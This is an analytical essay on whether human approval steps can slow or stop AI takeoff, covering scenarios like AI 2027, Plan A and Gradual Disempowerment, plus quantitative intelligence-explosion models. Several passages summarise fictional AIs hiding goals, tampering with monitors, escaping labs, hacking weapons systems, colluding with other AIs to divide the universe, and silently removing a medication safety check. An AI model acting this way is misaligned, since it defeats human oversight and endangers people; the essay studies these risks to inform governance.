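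More than a dozen governments accept, although Washington threatens sanctions and offers a share of American computing power to countries that allow inspections. They start with low-stakes tasks, but within weeks many have put Agent-4 in charge of targeting for drones and cruise missiles, and it hacks into the systems of those that haven't. Governments could switch it off at first, but that right gives them little power over Agent-4 once it controls the weapons.

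The two powers that refuse Agent-4 both have another strong model to use. Agent-4 itself reasons that countries without an alternative have more to lose by turning it away. The President can stop OpenBrain, the leading company, because it has a close rival, although people usually cite close rivals as the reason a leading company can't stop. He can move most of OpenBrain's chips to Elaris and carry on with a model that is safer because of Elaris's earlier caution.

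The last approval comes in December. Agent-4 and Deep-2, the improved Deep-1, propose to Elara-3 that the AIs leave Earth alone and divide the rest of the universe. They agree that Deep-2 will get half, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of America and its allies. Elara-3 reports everything to the White House, which accepts because it sees no other way forward. The White House could refuse, but only by risking a war with AIs that hold conventional and biological weapons. The other governments hear only about the public part of the deal, an arms control treaty, so their approval is nominal when it comes to the division.

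The treaty is a large-scale refusal in which governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for a few months. They later replace the ban on AI progress with a speed limit. The writer assumes that alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027* and that the American government reacts more competently. Kokotajlo finds the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises. So the story is better evidence of what a late refusal can achieve than of how likely a President is to make one.

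### Plan A: refusing before the takeoff

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) places the refusal earlier, before anyone has built an Agent-4. Larsen, Kokotajlo and four colleagues describe Plan A, a policy in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030.

Plan A recommends a course of action and predicts only what would happen if governments adopted it. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Citing the scenario as evidence that leaders will say no is therefore a misreading.

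The deal in *A short summary of AI 2040* begins with countries declaring their computing infrastructure and the whole world pausing new training runs. People can keep using existing models during the pause, and training resumes only after long negotiations, under shared rules. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* (2026), the rules hold AI at or below the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2039. Governments relax the limit from 2040 if further progress has been confirmed to be safe.

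Each country regulates its own companies and can verify what other countries are doing. No single world regulator approves increases in capability, so a company would answer to its own government, and that government would have to justify itself to the other countries.

The evidence comes from "total research transparency". 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) explains that companies would publish the activity of their frontier training datacentres, including model architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Datacentres that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about everything except the model weights, so that outsiders can check their work. This would give regulators far better evidence than in *AI 2027*, where outside evaluators see a cheaper model for a week. Rival companies would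 also have the skill and motive to find mistakes.

Enforcement depends on computing power being hard to hide. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large datacentres that countries could declare. The first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new datacentre. A secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. Countries would also cap growth in computing power and robots, and sell permits under the cap. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, these caps would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on what each country already has.

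Plan A's final sanction is to destroy the datacentres built after the deal if the deal breaks down. Kokotajlo worries that if it collapsed after several years, countries would otherwise restart the race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and everything would go even faster. Plan A calls this sanction "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

Plan A reverses the burden of proof that favours OpenBrain in *AI 2027*. The pause can continue indefinitely if nobody can show that alignment is solved. It is also easier for a country to refuse, because its rival has to refuse as well. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need without fearing that the other will cut corners.

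### Who says yes under Plan A?

The plan is less clear about how the parties would reach a decision. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an essay posted on LessWrong, first objects that the deal has no actual decision procedures. This matters most when the evidence is disputed. The essay compares the deal with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because both sides know that a missile launch can be detected. Deterrence would be much weaker if the only sign of a launch were a consensus among experts who notoriously disagree. The sign that an AI has become too dangerous is closer to that kind of consensus than to a detectable launch.

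Suppose an American regulator approves a new model and Chinese experts think the safety case is weak. China can read the research, but the regulator hasn't hidden anything and may not have broken a rule. Threatening to destroy datacentres would be a very blunt response to a disagreement about evidence. The threat suits a country that openly leaves the deal better than a regulator that is merely too lenient.

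Kokotajlo imagines something more continuous than a treaty with fixed rules. He compares it to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. They would probably settle many disputes before anyone threatened anything. But staff in constant contact still need to know whose refusal is final, and the wartime allies had a common enemy to keep them together. (The plan isn't unusually vague by the standards of its field. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, says that nobody has publicly gamed out a competing proposal in nearly as much depth.)

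The quality of the evidence is the other weak point. Kokotajlo warns that a smart, misaligned AI might conceal its goals until it no longer needs to. Publishing the training methods lets more people look for this problem but doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it. The plan's own list of ways it could fail includes regulators who defer too much to companies, and decision-makers whose bias towards their own success leads them to underestimate the risks when they approve safety cases. In either case, the approval would be nominal even though the monitoring worked.

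In Plan A, humans eventually stop being the main source of evidence. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough to solve alignment if only humans did the research, but he finds it plausible that a very large population of fast, aligned, human-level AIs could do it in a few years. According to ITmedia's description, AIs verify the next generation of AIs from 2040, and people can hand over control of infrastructure and the military. OpenBrain relies on a similar chain of trust in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but it has a few months to build one, whereas Plan A allows about ten years. The extra time makes it much more likely that the first AIs in the chain are trustworthy. Even so, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

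Many readers doubt that governments would agree. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* (2026) says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" about world leaders setting politics and greed aside. Kokotajlo has moved towards a less demanding first step, in which the United States regulates its own companies and then invites China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. If he is right, refusing alone has a much smaller downside than OpenBrain's leaders believe.

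On paper, Plan A has the strongest approval steps of any of these works, and I would class them as binding by design. The scenario assumes that governments adopt them, so it can't show whether real governments would.

### A government that takes over the decision

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post asks why governments this alarmed would leave AI companies in private hands. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that they won't. It expects a US government project to be running the effort to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers in a secure location. Aschenbrenner considers it absurd that the government would let a start-up build superintelligence, and he thinks proposals to license private developers miss the point.

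In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the power to refuse moves from chief executives to a chain of command that ends with the President. He wants the people in that chain to be willing to delay the next training run, or to use most of their computing power for alignment. He argues that a lead over China of one or two years, instead of one or two months, would make a great difference to safety, because the United States could use some of it to slow down.

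Aschenbrenner treats racing as a way to gain the power to refuse. But leaders who have raced for years out of fear of China may not want to give up any of their lead. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, for example, the President turns down a treaty because he is winning. *Situational Awareness* describes a binding approval held by very few people, but doesn't show them using it. Two years after *Situational Awareness* was published, AI Futures Project was still describing private companies racing one another.

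### Companies that don't know what they are approving

In two shorter stories, the people in charge have little chance to refuse because they don't learn what the AI is doing. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) follows U3, a model built by a company called OpenEye. U3 comes to think in a form its developers can't read. It hides its goals, tampers with the systems meant to monitor it and gets copies of itself out of the company. It then helps start a war between the United States and China and releases engineered pathogens.

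OpenEye's managers keep their jobs and formal powers for much of the scenario. Early on they could have shut U3 down, but the monitoring that should have given them a reason to do so was no longer reliable. Their approvals are nominal in the same way as the committee's approvals of Agent-5.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) but put the crucial moment even earlier. A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, overnight on 200,000 chips to work on famous math problems. During that run, Sable also works out how to keep its goals through the training that follows. It later escapes and eventually causes a plague that leaves people dependent on AI.

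An approval step before Sable's release would have come too late, because the damage begins during an experiment on Galvanic's own machines. Only the people who decided to train the model and start the run could have prevented it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the details as a forecast. They think the outcome is much easier to predict than how it comes about, so they want governments to ban the whole enterprise internationally. In their view, asking who approves each later step is mostly a distraction.

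Both stories assume an AI that is already good at deception when its makers first have reason to worry. They show how an approval can fail, but not how often it would, because each is a single invented case. If the first serious attempts at deception are clumsy, people may catch one while their refusal still has some effect, as OpenBrain's safety team does.

### When authority outlasts influence

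*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI needing to deceive anyone. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A government depends on citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and a company depends on workers and customers. This dependence gives people influence beyond their formal rights. For example, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that relies on taxpayers has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

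Kulveit and colleagues expect human influence to shrink as AI takes over the work. Each replacement may make sense by itself because the AI is cheaper or better, and an organisation that declines it may lose to one that accepts. The pressures also reinforce one another, since companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to shape laws, which can then favour further automation. Elections and boards may survive while voters and board members become less and less able to change what happens.

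Here approval becomes nominal for a different reason. Agent-5 corrupts the evidence, but in the gradual version an official might have accurate evidence and still be unable to refuse, because the ministry can no longer function without the system under review. Such an official fails the third of the four tests, being able to bear the consequences of saying no.

The argument also applies to Plan A, even if its approvals work as intended. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the scenario only 8% of Americans still have jobs in 2036–37, and a dividend supports the rest. Those people would keep their votes but would have almost no labour to withhold. Kokotajlo answers that many companies in many countries would offer equivalent AIs under transparent rules, so no corporation could use its AIs to manipulate elections. This would help against a monopoly, but it is less clear that it would restore the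 bargaining power people had when governments needed their work. I think Kulveit and colleagues have the stronger argument on that point.

### The case that institutions keep control

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, rather than in a sudden takeoff, and that people and institutions will stay in charge. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adoption, which moves at the speed of human and organisational change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them.

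Their case for continued control rests on several observations:

- In areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, organisations adopt AI slowly because they need evidence that it is reliable, and regulation often requires it.
- Nobody would give a system consequential decisions until it had proved itself in less critical ones.
- People can control an AI without fully solving alignment. They can audit and monitor it, limit its permissions and build in fail-safes.
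- As AI does more of the routine work, a growing share of human jobs will consist of specifying and supervising what it does.
- Competition doesn't always reward recklessness. In self-driving cars, companies with poor safety records fell behind.

On this account, approval steps are a large part of why adoption is slow. Most of them are binding, because a hospital or bank that isn't satisfied doesn't buy.

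The AI Futures Project's story about three rival companies includes an episode that fits this account. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update software for dispensing medication. The model removes a safety check that rarely triggers, knowing that this could cause overdoses, and doesn't tell the engineers. Four patients die. NeuroMorph takes the model off the market, and Congress requires companies to give the Department of Energy access to frontier models for evaluation. The hospital network approved the update without the evidence it needed, but NeuroMorph and Congress responded within weeks.

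However, most of these brakes apply to AI used outside the company that develops it, and AI research happens inside. A developer that uses its own model to write code and run experiments has no customer to persuade and no outside regulator to satisfy. Its staff already know how to use the model, and a failed experiment usually wastes computing time rather than killing patients. Kokotajlo wishes that AI companies would automate other people's jobs first and their own last, but says they are doing the opposite. He also argues that AI's need for large amounts of data matters less in AI research, which can generate its own data.

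Managers inside the company can still say no. Narayanan and Kapoor can also answer that a very capable AI in a laboratory doesn't yet have power over anything outside the laboratory. Institutions would still decide whether to let it run a power grid or an army, and they could take years to decide.

I find this answer convincing for an AI that waits for permission. The wait would give governments valuable time even after a fast takeoff inside a company. The answer is much less convincing for an AI like Agent-4, which gains power by breaking into systems and making offers to frightened governments. A good record in low-stakes work is also weak evidence of how such an AI would use more authority, since it would have every reason to behave well until it received it. The normal-technology view therefore probably describes most approvals in the wider economy better than the takeoff stories do,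 but leaves the approval of internal deployment largely unprotected.

### The works side by side

| Work | What kind of work it is | Who could refuse what | Does anyone refuse, and what follows? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, on three rival companies | Exploratory scenario | The President: further use of Agent-4 | Yes; OpenBrain obeys, but a stolen copy spreads | Binding at OpenBrain, without effect on the stolen copy |
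| The same scenario | Exploratory scenario | Other governments: hosting Agent-4 | Many do; more than a dozen accept it and lose control of weapons | Binding at first, then nominal for the hosts |
| AI Futures Project, on Plan A | Recommendation | Governments: training runs and increases in capability | Yes; superintelligence waits until 2040 | Binding by design; adoption is assumed |
| *Situational Awareness* | Forecast and argument, 2024 | A government chain of command: the next training run | No case shown | Binding in principle |
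| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* | Story | OpenEye: continued use of U3 | Not in time; U3 takes over | Nominal |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Story within an argument for a ban | Galvanic: training and running Sable | No; Sable escapes | Binding only before the run |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Argument about risk | Voters, officials and managers: further reliance on AI | Less and less; formal powers outlast real influence | Gradually nominal |
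| *AI as Normal Technology* | Argument against a sudden takeoff | Organisations and regulators: adoption in their own fields | Often; adoption takes decades | Binding outside AI companies |

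## Where are human approvals in the quantitative models?

Human approvals do not appear explicitly in the quantitative models, for one of three reasons. The model's definitions exclude them, a number estimated from past research already includes their effect, or the modeller leaves them out as a choice for other people to make.

### How the basic model works

Several of the models rest on an equation from the economics of innovation. Chan and colleagues write it as

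$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers adjusted for their skill and speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

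Once AI does all the research, the workforce grows in step with the software, so E becomes proportional to A. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A raised to the power λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β, so the dividing line is r = 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an imaginary laboratory that measures its progress in papers. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the next one takes six papers, which the two AI researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four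 AI researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer because the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of researchers, and r is about 0.6.

Suppose instead that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The first doubling still takes two months. The second takes a month and a half, because two AI researchers share the three papers it needs, and the third takes just over a month. Here r is about 1.7. If nothing else changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first eight months. That is impossible, so physical limits would have to bring r down before then.

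Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson also work through a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in under a year. They compare this, very roughly, to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware together. A low r therefore doesn't make approvals unnecessary, since these systems could already do all of a laboratory's research.

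Eth and Davidson also hold computing power constant. This is equivalent to refusing a laboratory any more chips, and its progress can accelerate anyway. They point out that most proposals for governing AI track hardware or set thresholds for training compute. In their model, the decisions that could still change the outcome are about how the laboratory uses the chips it already has.

### Approvals that a definition removes

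Eth and Davidson define full automation as AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. This removes many approvals along with the workers who give them, such as the engineer who reviews a colleague's code and the research lead who divides up computing time. The definition leaves chief executives, boards and regulators in place because they are not research workers. Eth and Davidson deal with them separately by looking at what happens "by default", which assumes that companies follow their short-term interests and that no social factors slow them down.

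The definition describes an ability, but the equation applies only if the AI is also permitted to use it. A company could own a system able to replace all its researchers and still require a person to approve each training run. E would then not be the only limit on progress, and doubling the AI workforce would not have the effect the equation predicts. Eth and Davidson supply the missing condition when they describe the feedback loop "with humans completely cut out of the cycle".

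Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is more explicit. It describes a company that has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, and rules out any further human bottlenecks. The company never pauses for people to understand what is happening, make sure the AI is safe or assess legal risk. The simulation therefore excludes even a pause like Anthropic's 24-hour window for Claude Mythos Preview, which was meant to make sure the AI was safe.

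Forethought runs the simulation many times with values drawn from wide ranges. Full automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster at the start, with a median of 8, and r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Software can improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before it reaches its limits. In about 60% of the runs, AI makes more than three years of progress in less than one year, and in about 20%, it makes more than ten. These are years of overall progress, and only half of past progress came from software, so software alone must make six years' worth of its usual gains to produce three years of overall progress.

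The paper discusses several of its assumptions at length, including how r falls as software approaches its limits and how quickly progress accelerates, but it doesn't return to the assumption that nobody pauses.

That assumption matters most at the beginning. Forethought estimates that software's usefulness to research has recently been doubling every three months. An eightfold speed-up shortens this to about 11 days. With the median values, each later doubling initially takes about 97% as long as the one before, and eventually progress slows. Most of the speed-up therefore comes when the company deploys the system internally. A person who could refuse that deployment would have more influence over the result than anyone who reviewed a later step, but the simulation starts just after that decision.

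One variant of the simulation shows where a later approval could fit. Forethought adds the time needed to train each new generation of AI and assumes that this time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. The AIs use some of their software improvements to speed up training. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changes, staying just under 60%.

An approval would also come between one generation and the next, but better software wouldn't automatically shorten it. If three people need a week to read a safety case, they still need a week when the research behind it takes a tenth of the time. The company could let AIs summarise the evidence or make the decision. The approval would then speed up as training does, but it would also be more likely to become nominal.

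### Approvals inside an estimate

*AI 2027* takes its multipliers from a different kind of model. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) first estimate how long people without AI assistance would need to get from one level of AI to the next on a fixed supply of chips. They then account for the speedup from AI, essentially by dividing that time by a progress multiplier that rises along the way.

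| From | To | Human-only time | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

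The times are medians. 19 years of human work would take about nine months at a constant multiplier of 25 and about four weeks at 250. The simulated figure of 0.3 years, or just under four months, is between the two.

Waiting for approvals would lower the multiplier, but Kokotajlo and Lifland do not include this in their estimate. For the superhuman coder, they consider better allocation of computing power, smaller experiments, less waste and more elaborate experiments, and they make a small deduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

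The largest of these factors, a speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times, depends on an approval. Companies normally divide their chips among many teams, partly because if one team had them all, they would sit idle while it wrote code. With very fast coders, a company could give all its chips to the most important project for a while and then switch to another. Someone has to decide on each switch, and if research leads argue for a week about whose project comes first, much of the speed-up disappears.

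To estimate the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland rely mostly on surveys. In one, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that each of their colleagues had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. They guessed that overall AI progress would speed up by a factor of between about 1.5 and 20. The question didn't mention approvals, so one employee may have pictured executives still approving every large run while another pictured nobody approving anything, and both guesses go into the same average.

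Kokotajlo and Lifland do answer a related objection based on Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. The objection is that if researchers spend 10% of their time on something AI can't speed up, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could choose much better experiments, so a company would learn more from each one even if it couldn't run more of them.

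This reply works for some approvals, but not for those that depend on the results. If a person has to sign off on every large experiment and the AIs choose experiments that are ten times as valuable, the company gets ten times as much progress from each signature. But if the company needs permission for every substantial increase in capability, better experiments only mean that it has to ask again sooner.

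Forethought's calculation implicitly includes approvals in a similar place. It divides the recent doubling time of three months by the initial speed-up, for which Forethought's median estimate is 8. That doubling time comes from years in which managers allocated chips, engineers reviewed one another's code and executives approved large training runs. Dividing all of it by 8 implies that these people also make their decisions eight times as fast. The median is lower than most of the estimates Forethought collected, which would leave some room for slow managers, but the reason Forethought gives for its caution is that earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

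Approvals have less effect on estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research workforce grew. If approvals always took up a tenth of everyone's time, they would slow progress by a constant factor without changing either growth rate, so r could be well above 1 even in a field that requires many approvals. Forethought starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision by the research group Epoch and makes five adjustments to reach its median of 1.2. The adjustments account for things like improved capabilities and a fixed supply of chips, but none concerns approvals.

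But an r estimated this way is a poor guide when approvals take a fixed number of days and everything else speeds up. Approvals that once took a tenth of the total time could come to take half of it, and later nearly all of it. The equation would still predict acceleration because r describes only the research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general model, in which an approval could be represented separately. It treats AI progress as a network of feedback loops and describes each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. In an invented example, AI that is 10% better raises research output by 5%, which makes AI another 4% better. The second improvement is smaller than the first,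 so the effect dies out.

If an approval in such a network took just as long however good the AI became, its link would have an elasticity close to zero. The calculation multiplies the elasticities, so that link would weaken every loop that passed through it. The result would depend heavily on whether research could bypass the approval.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation from existing data that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. Any approvals that slowed companies down in the period covered would have affected those data. The loops could therefore be weak partly because people review code or ration chips, and could be getting stronger partly because companies have stopped requiring them to. If so, companies could strengthen the loops further by dropping more reviews, even without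 better AI.

### Approvals left as a choice

*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a companion to *AI 2027*, estimates when a leading company will have an AI that can do all the coding its best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The estimate assumes no solar flare, pandemic, nuclear war or other large catastrophe, no serious disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves. It therefore treats a delay that a chief executive could order the same way as an outside disaster, though the paper is explicit that its dates exclude both.

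The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier models for *AI 2027* did. A large part of the change comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point. By comparison, OpenAI's pause in August 2026 lasted two weeks, so a single technical judgement can move a forecast much further than a typical refusal would. The model's milestones are abilities, such as being able to do all of a company's coding, so it does not forecast whether anyone will let AI use them.

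Chan and colleagues keep human choices apart from their four frictions. They give evidence on each friction:

- *Diminishing returns.* They average estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But the 90% interval for r extends below 1 in two of the three subfields.
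- *Compute and data.* If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether they must. The supply of internet data will probably grow too slowly after 2028, though AI research can generate some of its own data by testing changes and seeing which ones work.
- *Tasks that are hard to automate.* Modelling suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome them. There are no data on which tasks will remain.
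- *Processes that take time.* Companies might avoid the wait for long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but it is unclear how far this can go.

A required approval resembles the last two frictions because it takes time and is a task that AI doesn't do. But automating an approval, unlike automating a difficult research task, may remove the only point at which someone could refuse. Similarly, a company that keeps improving one model to avoid long training runs, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, also avoids any rule that applies to new runs.

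Chan and colleagues mention regulation as a source of delay, but for technology in general. They write that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and compliance with any relevant rules take time. They don't apply the point about rules to AI research itself. This fits current reporting rules, which either don't properly cover internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report.

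Chan and colleagues discuss approvals in their policy section, as requirements that governments could set. Their mildest proposal is for companies to report how they decide whether to expand the internal use of an AI, and where AIs take part in high-stakes research decisions. Officials could then see whether a company's approvals were nominal, but could not refuse anything. Independent evaluators could also test systems before internal deployment. They could even work inside the companies, an arrangement the paper compares to the American regulation of nuclear power and banks. The evaluators could refuse approval only if a government gave them that power.

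Other proposals do let governments refuse permission. Governments could set conditions for continuing to develop or deploy a system, such as adequate safety measures or a limit on how fast capabilities may increase. They could also prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads in datacentres. Chan and colleagues want these tools ready in advance because an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking. They also warn that a government could abuse them, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one. Two of Chan's co-authors, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, work for companies that would have to comply.

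The limit on capability increases translates most directly into the equation, as a maximum growth rate that applies whatever the values of λ and β. If r is above 1, progress accelerates until it reaches the limit and then continues at a steady rate, as it would if r were exactly 1.

Eth and Davidson describe another route to the same steady growth in the one passage where they let human reactions affect the pace of progress. Without such reactions, steady growth would require an r of exactly 1, which seems an unlikely coincidence. People might, however, add barriers when progress felt too fast and remove them when it felt too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. Progress could then fluctuate around a constant rate even if the underlying r were above 1.

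For this to work, people would have to notice the acceleration and agree on a barrier in time. With an r of 3 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, so software would be 32 times better after about ten weeks. Governments took weeks to impose some lockdowns even with daily infection figures, and the equivalent figures for AI research are available mainly inside the companies.

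Eth and Davidson therefore suggest that companies commit in advance not to develop systems that push software progress past a threshold, for example five times its recent pace, unless they have taken certain precautions, such as requiring an outside party to approve high-stakes decisions. Forethought's median estimate is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times as fast, which would exceed that threshold. The outside party would have to decide before the company put the system to work, without having seen how it behaved in use.

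### Should a model leave choices out?

There is a good case for leaving out assumptions about how people will respond. A board deciding whether to require a sign-off needs to know what would happen without one. If the modeller had already assumed that the board would refuse, the forecast would look reassuring, and the board might see less reason to refuse. Eth and Davidson say they wrote partly to alert people to the current path so that they could change it. Assuming a response would have made that harder.

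A modeller would also struggle to find a realistic probability of refusal. The equation's exponents come from years of data on software and researchers, but AI companies publish little about what they have refused. The head of OpenAI's safety committee, for instance, would not say whether it had ever stopped a release. An invented probability could make the result look more complete without making it more accurate.

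Readers often mistake the result for a forecast, and the way modellers present it encourages this. Forethought gives its figures of 60% and 20% near the top of the paper, but states the condition that nobody pauses later, in a description of the scenario. In its list of limitations, it notes that holding computing power constant is a conservative assumption, but doesn't mention that ruling out pauses pushes the result in the other direction.

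The 60% assumes that people don't pause for long enough to keep three years of progress from happening in one year. A reader who thinks there is an even chance of such a pause would forecast 30%.

*Takeoff Forecast* has the same problem with dates. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the paper's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. The interval is wide because of uncertainty about how hard the research is and how the returns diminish, and it does not allow for refusals. A government that stopped all training runs for five years would delay the early dates as well as the late ones.

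It is therefore reasonable to leave approvals out of the calculation but misleading to leave them out of the headline. Readers have the most trouble adding approvals back when they are hidden inside an estimate. If a forecast is explicitly based on no government slowdown, readers who expect one can add it. But a reader who suspects that a multiplier of 25 doesn't account for a weekly sign-off has no separate figure to correct, and can't tell how much of the sign-off the survey respondents had already taken into account.

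Modellers could deal with much of this by adding a variant with approvals. Forethought has already run its simulation with retraining time and with a gradual approach to full automation. The new variant would also need, for each generation of AI, the length of the approval process and the share of research that stops while people decide.

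## How much would a required approval slow automated research?

Suppose a laboratory needs permission before it puts each new generation of its AI to work, and all research stops while it waits. The models in the previous section leave this out, so the formula here is this reference's own illustration. At human speed, a generation takes W weeks of work and g weeks of approval. If AI does the work m times faster and the approval takes as long as before, the speed-up is

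$$S = \frac{W+g}{W/m+g}$$

Let W be 52 weeks and m be 50, OpenBrain's multiplier for September 2027 in *AI 2027*. This assumes that the multiplier doesn't already include time spent waiting for approval. With no approval, a year's work takes about a week. A one-day approval adds a day, and research is still about 44 times as fast as at human speed. A two-week approval reduces the speed-up to about 18 times, and a four-week approval reduces it to about 11.

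As AI gets faster, W/m shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of (W + g)/g, which is 27 for a two-week approval.

| Length of approval | Speed-up if AI works 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 250 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 250 | None |
| One day | 9.8 | 44 | 149 | 365 |
| Two weeks | 7.5 | 18 | 24 | 27 |
| Four weeks | 6.1 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
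| Thirteen weeks | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5 |

This is Amdahl's law applied to an approval. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on chip design, writes the law as

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

where f is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how much faster it gets. If f is W/(W + g) and s is m, the two formulas are the same. In Wang's example, a tool speeds up a fifth of the work by a factor of 20, and the whole job goes only 1.235 times as fast.

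A two-week approval takes up less than 4% of the research cycle at human speed, but about two thirds of it at a multiplier of 50. With these numbers, the work takes as long as the approval at a multiplier of 26. Research then runs at half the maximum speed the approval allows, and making the AIs even faster brings smaller and smaller gains.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to AI-assisted work in general, and treats the human thinking that new problems require as the part that doesn't speed up. A laboratory can't do without that thinking until AI can replace it, but it can abolish an approval at any time.

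### Would research still be dangerously fast?

With a two-week approval, the laboratory still does a year's research every three weeks. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion by packing a decade of progress into each year. To keep the speed-up below 10, an approval would have to take at least 4.6 weeks per generation at a multiplier of 50, or 5.8 weeks if the AIs were infinitely fast.

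An approval does rule out the most extreme kind of takeoff, in which capability goes to infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this can't happen if the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time, can't fall below some minimum. Progress can then never be faster than in a loop that always takes that minimum, however much each round adds. Ord expects the minimum to come from technical constraints, but an approval that takes a fixed time in every round would have the same effect.

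A required approval is a weak limit in practice. If each generation doubled the software's efficiency and needed a two-week approval, 26 doublings would still fit into a year, making the software about 67 million times as efficient. Software would probably reach its physical limits well before that point.

### What happens during the wait

The formula assumes a blocking review, in which all the work stops. Laboratories have less drastic options.

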